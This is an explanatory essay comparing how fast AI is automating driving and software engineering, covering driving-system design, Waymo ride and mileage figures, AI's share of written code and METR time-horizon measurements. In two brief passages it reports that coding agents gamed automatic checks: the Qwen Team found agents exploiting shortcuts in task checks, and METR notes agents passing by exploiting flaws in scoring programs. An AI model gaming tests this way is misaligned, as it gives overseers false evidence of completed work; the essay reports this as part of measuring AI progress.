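# Will AI automate software engineering before driving? Comparing the pace of progress in the two fields

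## Self-driving cars, coding agents and the argument that links them

Self-driving cars and coding agents both automate skilled work. In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, with or without a human watching. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since at least the 1980s, whereas coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. Because self-driving cars have the longer history, some engineers have treated them as a guide to how quickly AI will automate software engineering, though others think the comparison is misleading.

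### How a self-driving car works

For more than two decades, most developers built a driving system as a chain of separate modules (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Sensors, typically cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), collect raw data. Software compares these data with a stored map to locate the car precisely. A perception module identifies other vehicles, pedestrians and drivable road, and estimates how fast everything is moving. A prediction module forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a safe and comfortable path, and a control module turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If a cyclist is riding toward a parked van, perception labels both, prediction forecasts that the cyclist will swing out, planning slows the car to leave room, and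 control applies the brakes.

Engineers can test, repair or replace each module on its own, which makes faults easier to find. Rare situations, known in the field as the long tail, are harder to deal with because their variety is effectively unlimited. Engineers can spend years adding hand-written rules for events that human drivers handle by intuition. The connections between modules also cause problems. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that engineers may tune a perception module to score well at detecting objects when those scores have little to do with good planning.

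The alternative, end-to-end learning, is to train one neural network on the whole task, from sensor data to steering and acceleration. During training, errors in the final driving output lead to adjustments throughout the network, which is how it learns which features of a scene matter. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez divide the training of such networks into two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to predict what competent human drivers did with the wheel and pedals. This produces natural-feeling driving, but the network remains weak in situations that are rare in the data. In the second, reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as wider safety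 margins or fewer human interventions. Much of this practice takes place in simulation, where developers can stage dangerous events without hurting anyone.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has ended up with a design between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large learned parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The second, which handles both images and language, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire ahead. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Engineers train the parts jointly, so the training is end-to-end even though the system still has modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that the companies exaggerate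 their differences, which seems right for the learned components.

Waymo still uses a separate validation layer to check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The company argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a pure end-to-end network is too opaque to trust without such a check. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a similar case in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since a shortcut would erode its head start.

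### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels turn on what the human still has to do:

- **Level 0:** the human does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the system handles either steering or speed, but not both at once.
- **Level 2:** the system handles steering and speed together, while the human watches the road and supervises.
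- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving under certain conditions and also copes with its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop.
- **Level 5:** the system does what a Level 4 system does, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage.

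"Supervised driving" means Level 2 automation, in which the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human must watch and be ready to take over. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that someone who has to pay attention is still driving. A disengagement occurs when the human takes over or the system gives up control. "Driverless operation" means that a car drives on public roads with no human in the vehicle responsible for taking over, which requires at least Level 4. A driverless car may still receive remote assistance, which is advice from people elsewhere when the car is stuck or unsure. SAE International includes a remote assistant among the possible human roles at Levels 4 and 5.

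A driverless car also has a service area, meaning the places and conditions in which its makers designed it to operate and regulators allow it to. Engineers call the design limits its operational design domain. The level gives little idea of how hard the driving is unless the reader also knows those limits. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International notes, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology.

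### From desert races to driverless rides

Carnegie Mellon University began its Navlab self-driving projects in 1984. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a 150-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the second race in 2005, and in 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city. Google started its self-driving project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. The project became Waymo in December 2016. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 and launched in Austin in March 2025. Tesla launched its own service in Austin that June, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

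### How a coding agent works

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program called a harness, which connects the model to tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to open a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a common definition, that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

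The loop separates an agent from earlier code completion tools. A completion tool suggests the next line or block, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A programmer can give an agent a whole task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a feature and make sure the tests pass. (Tests are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.) The agent first searches the project for relevant code. It then edits the code, using the compiler's error messages as a guide, until the code compiles, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the failure message goes back into the model's input and the agent tries another change. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete. Depending on the settings, the programmer approves every sensitive action or none of them.

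This loop takes very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows how coding agents work through a minimal one called Ark, whose central loop is 18 lines long. Ark's five tools let the model list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by returning its proposed changes. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Ark sends it the relevant history each time. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model. Two open-weight models that Valente had tried earlier often failed to follow the required format or produce usable changes. Ten tasks are too few to measure much, but the contrast fits the view of Robbes and colleagues that the model contributes more than anything else to an agent's performance.

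Developers train these models in stages, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. The team started with a general language model and trained it further on text and code, including roughly 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of code arranged as whole projects. It then trained the model on worked examples of agents completing tasks. To let the model practice with feedback, the team assembled many programming tasks that a computer can check. Some came from real repairs on GitHub, where programmers share and store code. The team made about 800,000 others by inserting bugs into working programs. It kept a bug only if the program then failed its existing tests and removing the bug fixed the failure.

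Tasks like these provide a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer can calculate, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the computer runs the tests, and training makes successful behavior more likely. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model behind its agent Codex. But automatic checks can be flawed. The Qwen Team used other agents to set up its practice tasks, found that these agents sometimes exploited superficial shortcuts in the checks, and had to filter out checks that did not work.

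Coding agents are now trained in much the same way as driving systems, first on human examples and then through reinforcement learning. But a coding agent can practice on actual software, while a driving system does much of its practice in simulated traffic.

### From code completion to agents

GitHub previewed Copilot, which completes lines and blocks of code, in 2021. On 12 March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser. Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source projects. The previous best was 1.96%. By the time OpenAI released Codex in May 2025, several competing agents were in use. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects in their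 sample had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

### The argument under Peterman's essay

In mid-March 2024, Devin's announcement prompted Ryan Peterman, a software engineer who writes a newsletter about engineering careers, to consider whether AI would replace engineers. His essay *How AI Will Affect Your Career* builds on a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. Karpathy expected the automation of software engineering to look like the automation of driving, and Peterman compared the two across four stages.

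| Stage | Driving | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans drive, and developers collect data | Humans write code, and developers collect data |
| 2 | AI helps with well-defined tasks, such as keeping in lane | AI completes a few lines of code |
| 3 | AI takes on turns, lane changes and traffic lights | AI writes larger pieces of code, and agents coordinate tools |
| 4 | AI has every feature, and developers work through the long tail until full autonomy | The same |

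Peterman also pointed out that Google had begun its driving project in 2009, and that fifteen years later the public was only starting to see limited testing. Peterman conceded that the two cases were not strictly comparable, but expected humans to oversee AI-written code for a long time. The clearly specified work that junior engineers do would be automated first. Requests such as making a company's infrastructure more efficient would take much longer, because the engineer knows the problem but still has to work out how to solve it.

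Peterman's argument combines a claim about the order of the stages with a claim about how long they take. Software could go through all four stages in that order but much faster than self-driving cars.

A reader who commented on the essay disputed only the pace, and expected software to move quite a bit faster than autonomous vehicles had. The reader argued that developers can try things out more safely in software, that far more people are working on it, and that better AI helps to produce still better AI. Peterman called these points valid but replied that software engineering might be harder than driving, since fewer people can do it. Peterman added that nobody knew what would happen, but that it would probably be quite some time before AI automated the job.

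Peterman's counterargument works only if work that few humans can do is also hard for machines. Otherwise, programmers could be scarce simply because people take a long time to train. A participant in an online discussion of Devin, *Is the future of coding just not coding?* (2024), gave a different reason to think software is harder. The goal of driving is easy to state: reach a destination, obey the traffic rules and avoid accidents. For most software beyond simple demonstrations, explaining to an agent what the program should do is a large part of the work. This objection does not depend on how many people can program, and it is consistent with Peterman's point about ambiguous requests.

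In March 2026 Karpathy said he had not written a line of code in months, according to Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. As a prominent AI researcher, he is not a typical programmer, and he may still decide what to build and check the result.

The discussion below is organised around four considerations from this exchange. The reader raised the first three. Iteration safety is how little harm is done when a system under development tries something and fails. Research effort includes money, data and computing power as well as people. Self-acceleration is AI progress that makes further AI progress faster. Peterman's reply added the fourth, the difficulty of the work itself. Neither of them defined "automated", though, and an agent that writes all of a programmer's code while the programmer reviews it would meet some definitions but not others.

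## What counts as automated, and which field got there first

When people say that AI has automated a job, they may mean that it does some of the work alone, that it does most of the work, that it could do all of it, or that it has put most of the workers out of a job. Driving and software have not reached these points in the same order. The comparison needs an exact version of each:

1. **Limited service:** AI does whole pieces of work for paying customers within stated limits, and no human has the task of catching its errors before they take effect.
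2. **Majority share:** AI does more than half of all the work in the field, with or without human supervision, in some unit such as miles or lines of code.
3. **Full range:** AI can do the whole job without supervision, anywhere and in any conditions that a competent human could manage.
4. **Replacement:** the number of people paid to do the job has fallen by more than half because AI does it instead.

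A company could reach limited service with one car in one suburb, and it could reach majority share while its engineers still checked every line of code. Full range concerns what a system can do, so a system could reach it years before being widely used. Replacement also depends on costs, law and demand.

### Driverless rides since 2020

Driving reached limited service in October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area. The service grew slowly at first, and Waymo (2023) did not publish results from its first million driverless miles until early 2023. Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, counting only Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by late October it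 was operating in 15 US cities (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*).

Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. That tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings in 22 months, or one about every 6.6 months. Two more counts, for May 2023 and April 2025, from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* show that growth slowed.

| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
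|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5.2 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

Late 2026 data suggest that growth has slowed further. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the ride figures that California requires robotaxi operators to report for July to September. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but at that rate rides take about 20 months to double. Rides for the quarter fell 3% from the quarter before. Most of the weakness came in July and August, around the end of a pause in freeway driving that had lasted more than two months.

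California is Waymo's largest market and one of its oldest, so the company may be growing faster elsewhere. There are two rough ways to estimate Waymo's national total in September. California's busiest week in April had about 330,000 rides, roughly two-thirds of the 500,000 a week that Waymo was providing nationally in March. If California's share was the same in September, the national total was about 540,000 rides a week. The second estimate uses fleet size, which *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) puts at 3,800 cars or more, with about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those, the total was about 650,000 rides a week.

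Either way, rides rose by between 8% and 30% in six months. On the earlier trend, they would have reached about 940,000 a week. Waymo (2025) expected to pass a million a week by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high, because it includes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, while the state's figures imply about 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

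It is not clear what is holding growth back. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, but 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new territory, or that the freeway pause left cars badly distributed. If the fleet has outgrown demand, Waymo's immediate problem in California is finding passengers rather than improving the cars' driving.

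Other companies in the US and China have followed Waymo, so limited service in driving does not depend on one company or one country's rules. Tesla's service became driverless in the sense used here in January 2026, when it began carrying some passengers in Austin without a safety monitor. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. Its rides were free at launch, so they did not yet count as limited service. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had been providing that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless services there.

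### Remote assistance and supervised trips

Driverless cars still get help from people. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter, so the number of stops grew in proportion to the miles driven, including miles without passengers.

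Whether such a car is driverless depends on what the remote worker does. If the worker steered and braked, the car would still have a human driver. A remote assistant instead answers questions, such as whether the car may go around a blocked lane, and the car carries out the maneuver itself. The car must also stay safe while it waits for an answer or if the connection fails. A car with remote assistance meets the definition of limited service because nobody is watching the road for it.

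The amount of human work also appears to be small. If each stop took five minutes of an assistant's time and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, assistants would have worked about 13,500 hours in the quarter, or roughly 0.6% of the 2.2 million or so hours the cars drove. Both assumptions are guesses, and the figure leaves out staff who wait for calls, clean cars or collect stranded ones. Even so, the estimate would have to be far too low for remote assistants to be working nearly as many hours as human drivers would.

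A Tesla under supervised driving is the reverse case. Even if it crosses a city without the person in the driver's seat touching the controls, the trip does not count as limited service, because that person was responsible for catching mistakes. The trip shows only that the driver did not intervene that time. A system that needed rescuing once in a hundred trips would complete the other 99 without intervention, but it would not be safe enough to carry passengers unsupervised. Disengagement data measure how often drivers take over.

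The trip does count toward majority share, which includes supervised work. This matters for the comparison with software because most published figures for AI-written code describe code that people then review.

### Code that a human skimmed, and code that nobody read

Shapiro (2026), in *The Five Levels*, modeled a scale of AI programming on the levels used for cars, after watching dozens of companies adopt the tools. Willison (2026) lists the steps, starting with code completion. Further up, AI writes most of the code and the developer reviews it full-time. Above that, the developer acts as a manager, working on specifications while agents do the rest. At the top is the "dark software factory", named after factories that need no lights because only robots work there. Only the dark factory would meet the definition of limited service. A developer who reviews code full-time does roughly what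 a supervising driver does.

Code that an agent wrote and a human only skimmed is harder to classify. The human was supposed to catch errors but may have done it badly, like a supervising driver who looks at a phone. By the definition above, this is still supervised work. Otherwise, the same code from the same agent would count as automated if its reviewer was careless. But careless supervision weakens any claim that people are keeping the code safe.

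Reviewers do have more time than supervising drivers. A driver may have a second or two to correct a mistake, whereas code can wait until someone has read it, so coding agents can work alone for much longer. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured how long the agent worked between messages from its user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

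Even careful reviewers miss many bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of an automated reviewer on the company's past code changes. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had written that code, and the bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time.

An app that nobody reviewed is a simpler case. If someone who cannot read code pays for an agent, asks it for a booking system and puts the result into use, AI has done a whole piece of work without supervision, and software has reached limited service. This milestone has no obvious date, because no company announced a first unreviewed app the way Waymo announced its first driverless rides. The practice was common enough by February 2025 for Karpathy to name it "vibe coding", so 2025 is a reasonable estimate, about five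 years after driving reached the same stage.

The definition does not require the work to be good. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Veracode, a security company, tested more than 100 models and found that their code passed its security checks only 56% of the time. To illustrate how the risks add up, if an app had five such pieces of code and their results were independent, which is unlikely in practice, all five would pass about one time in 18. A driverless taxi with a comparable record would not stay on the road, but a faulty booking system can run for months before anyone notices. Software could reach limited service partly because its customers accept risks that passengers would not.

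### The share of miles and the share of code

Software is far ahead on majority share. For driving, that share is the miles driverless cars cover divided by the miles all vehicles cover. Waymo's total was 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, and it grew by about 100.6 million miles in six months to reach the 271.3 million at the end of June. All US vehicles covered 1,643.6 billion miles over the same six months, according to the government's *Traffic Volume Trends*.

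100.6 million ÷ 1,643,600 million ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%

Driverless Waymos therefore accounted for about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the US. This share is slightly inflated because Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its count during the period, bringing in up to 8.6 million miles, some of them driven before it began. However, the count also leaves out miles driven in newer cities such as Miami and Dallas. A yearly calculation gives nearly the same share. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 210 million a year, compared with 3,323.8 billion miles for all US vehicles in 2025.

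Going from 0.006% to half of all miles would take 13 doublings. That would take about seven years at one doubling every 6.6 months, or about 22 years at California's recent pace for rides. These are not forecasts, since growth rarely stays constant over so many doublings, but the gap between them shows how much the timing depends on whether the 2026 slowdown lasts.

For software, the best-documented figures come from the companies that build AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. By September it was writing more than 90% of contributions, according to the company's stock market filing (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The two figures may not measure the same thing. The May figure is a share of lines merged into production,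 but Anthropic did not define "contribution" in its filing or say how much of the code reached production without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out.

Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google's engineers review this code before accepting it.

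Elsewhere the numbers are lower and less consistent. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, Thubron collected claims from a dozen companies, including 60% at Airbnb, about 50% at Robinhood and 35% at the streaming service Fubo. The payments company Chime said its figure rose from 29% to 84% in four months. It is hard to believe that AI's share of the work grew that much. Chime was counting AI-assisted code, and a whole change can count as assisted even if the developer used an agent only for small edits. Other companies count only AI-generated code, and some count new code while others count shipped code.

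Surveys cover more of the industry but rely on developers' own estimates. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, found in 2026 that AI generated 47% of code. The code-checking company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which covered the Sonar survey, notes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured.

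According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code alone accounted for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. That is much lower than the surveys suggest, but it covers only one product and only public projects. The evidence suggests that AI writes roughly half of new code, with a wide margin of error, and well over half at some of the leading AI companies.

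### Why miles and lines of code are unlike units

On these figures AI's share of software is thousands of times its share of driving. The ratio means little, for several reasons.

People usually drive because someone or something has to get somewhere, so a driverless mile with a passenger mostly replaces a mile that a person would have driven. AI, however, can add code that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose an Anthropic engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. The company says the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much by the second quarter of 2026, which would be 800 lines a day. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's whole output in 2024. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, so its engineers probably type much less than 160 lines. But AI's share can reach 80% without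 any fall in the amount people write.

The volume of code per engineer has since grown further, to over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and said that even the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, so the newer figure does not mean that each engineer gets 45 times as much done. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job. An agent that writes a thousand lines may have left a person to decide what they were for and whether they worked, whereas a car that drives a mile has done all the driving in that mile.

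Miles are also a flawed unit. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried nobody, and Waymo chooses where its cars go. A mile in central San Francisco demands far more of a driver than a mile of empty highway.

The largest difference is supervision. The 0.006% figure counts only driverless miles, while the software figures mostly count work that people check. One fairer comparison would include supervised driving. Even if Americans drove 10 billion miles a year with supervised automation, that would be only 0.3% of the total, and software would still be far ahead. Another would count only AI-written code that reaches users without human review. No good figure exists for this, but software would lead if more than one new line in 16,000 reached users that way. That seems close to certain, given how many people now build apps without being able to read the code. Software therefore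 keeps its lead in share under either comparison, but the lead is smaller.

### The whole job, and the people who do it

Neither field has reached full range. In driving, full range corresponds to Level 5 on the SAE scale, and Waymo's service is Level 4. The service areas in Herger's list add up to about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of US land. Waymo concentrates on cities, so these areas contain a much larger share of the country's people and traffic. But an ordinary licensed driver can also handle a mountain road or an unfamiliar town without waiting for a company to open service there.

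Coding agents have no service area in this sense, since anyone can use one on any project and it will produce something. They are limited instead by the kind of work, especially when the goal is unclear. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, which is a reason for some caution about the level, if not the trend. Anthropic also reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

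Anthropic later used the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. The share had been under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. AI research differs from ordinary software engineering, but the two overlap a good deal, and a company that makes coding agents is a likely place for full autonomy to appear first.

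A test of full range would use whole assignments. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, comes closer to this than most tests. Agents attempt real freelance projects, including web apps, and human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones. But the index doesn't test deciding what to ask for, because a client has already done that.

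Replacement is further off in both fields. Waymo has a few thousand cars in a country where millions of people drive for a living. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to nearly all of it. A company growing that fast is a poor guide to the profession, but it shows that AI can take over most of the coding without the employer needing fewer people.

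| Threshold | Driving | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Limited service | October 2020, in the Phoenix area | About 2025, for small apps that nobody reviews |
| Majority share | Not reached: about 0.006% of US miles in early 2026 | Google and Anthropic by spring 2026; close to half across the industry in 2026, by survey |
| Full range | Not reached | Not reached |
| Replacement | Not reached | Not reached |

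## Measuring both kinds of progress on one scale

The milestones above show how far each field has come, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the technology is improving, because the number of robotaxi rides also depends on fleet sizes and permits, and AI's share of code also depends on how many companies buy the tools. Comparing the pace of improvement requires a unit that suits both kinds of work. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

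### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure and applied it to software in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has since expanded its set of tasks and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average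 would.

An AI model then attempts every task six times, using a harness and tools. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR's staff check suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR then compares the model's successes and failures with the time people needed, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

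Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a larger a, while b determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = a ÷ b.

The average value of b on METR's tasks is roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

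The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, though people often take it to be the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which the agent may solve every time and others never. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

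### A time horizon for driving

In July 2025, METR extended the measure to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, mostly by reusing published test scores. Nobody has a set of timed driving tasks that successive versions of a car's software have all attempted, so METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two independent apps. METR discarded software versions with few recorded miles and adjusted the rest to an equal mix of city and highway miles. It counted each disengagement as a failure and calculated the mean time between failures by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

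The last step assumes that the system is equally likely to fail in any minute of driving. The probability of driving for time t without a failure is then e^(−t ÷ M), where M is the mean time between failures. This probability falls to 50% when t is M × ln(2), or about 0.69 × M. The horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long stretches without a failure raise the mean.

Suppose a car averages 300 miles between disengagements, half of them in cities and half on highways:

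150 ÷ 30 + 150 ÷ 60 = 7.5 hours

7.5 × 0.693 ≈ 5.2 hours

Such a car would have an even chance of driving for 5.2 hours before its driver had to take over.

METR found that the horizon of Tesla's supervised driving was doubling about every 20 months. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen grew at a similar pace but were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning. Growth looked exponential or slightly faster in every field METR examined, including driving. But over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold.

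These figures compare how fast the two fields are improving, and the field that is improving faster could still have the shorter horizon. The best coding models had horizons of about 100 minutes in early 2025, compared with 5.2 hours for the car in the example.

### Software and driving since 2025

Coding models have kept improving at the faster pace. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models, from which the doubling times can be calculated.

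| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The newest of these estimates, for Claude Opus 4.6, is also the least certain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR researcher David Rein warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". This uncertainty has less effect on the estimated pace. The horizon would have doubled about every 4.8 months since o1 if its true value was 5 hours, and every 2.1 months if it was 66 hours.

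The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, according to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its enlarged set and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

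METR's November 2026 update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

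METR's driving estimate is from July 2025 and covers none of the software Tesla has released since. If Tesla's trend had continued, its horizon would have grown about 1.8-fold by December 2026, while the software engineering horizon would have grown about 19-fold at one doubling every four months. Tesla may have done better than its old trend. Its driverless rides in Austin suggest improvement there, but a small service in one city is weak evidence about how often ordinary owners take over from the system.

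### Problems with the driving estimate

Tesla owners choose when to turn the system on. METR acknowledges that owners may use it only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the horizon look too long. This would distort the doubling time only if owners' habits changed. Owners who came to trust the system might use it on harder streets, which would make its progress look slower than it was, or they might stop taking over at every small hesitation, which would make its progress look faster.

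Changes in owners' habits would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. A horizon that doubles every six months, the slow end of METR's range for software and reasoning, grows tenfold in 20 months, while Tesla's doubled in that time. For Tesla to have improved as fast, changes in habits would have had to mask a further fivefold improvement every 20 months.

The two horizons also define failure differently. A disengagement counts as a failure even if the driver took over only because the car was in the wrong lane or too timid. A coding agent can make a dozen mistakes during a task and still succeed if it corrects them before the end. The driving measure is therefore stricter in one respect, because it counts errors that the car might have recovered from by itself.

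A long drive may not be a long task in METR's sense. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. Much of driving is like this. The fifth hour on a highway is not usually harder than the first, and the car doesn't need a record of how it handled earlier traffic. In a long software task, a programmer may have to fix one fault to discover the next, while keeping track of what has already failed. So the driving horizon mainly measures how rarely the system makes errors, while the software horizon also reflects how complicated a problem the agent can solve.

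METR considers the absence of Waymo a bigger problem than owners' habits. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data METR would need. The company has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR finds it unclear what the claim means. If 2,000 miles is a fair reading, and half of those miles were in cities, Waymo had a horizon of about 35 hours in 2017, far longer than that of any language model at the time.

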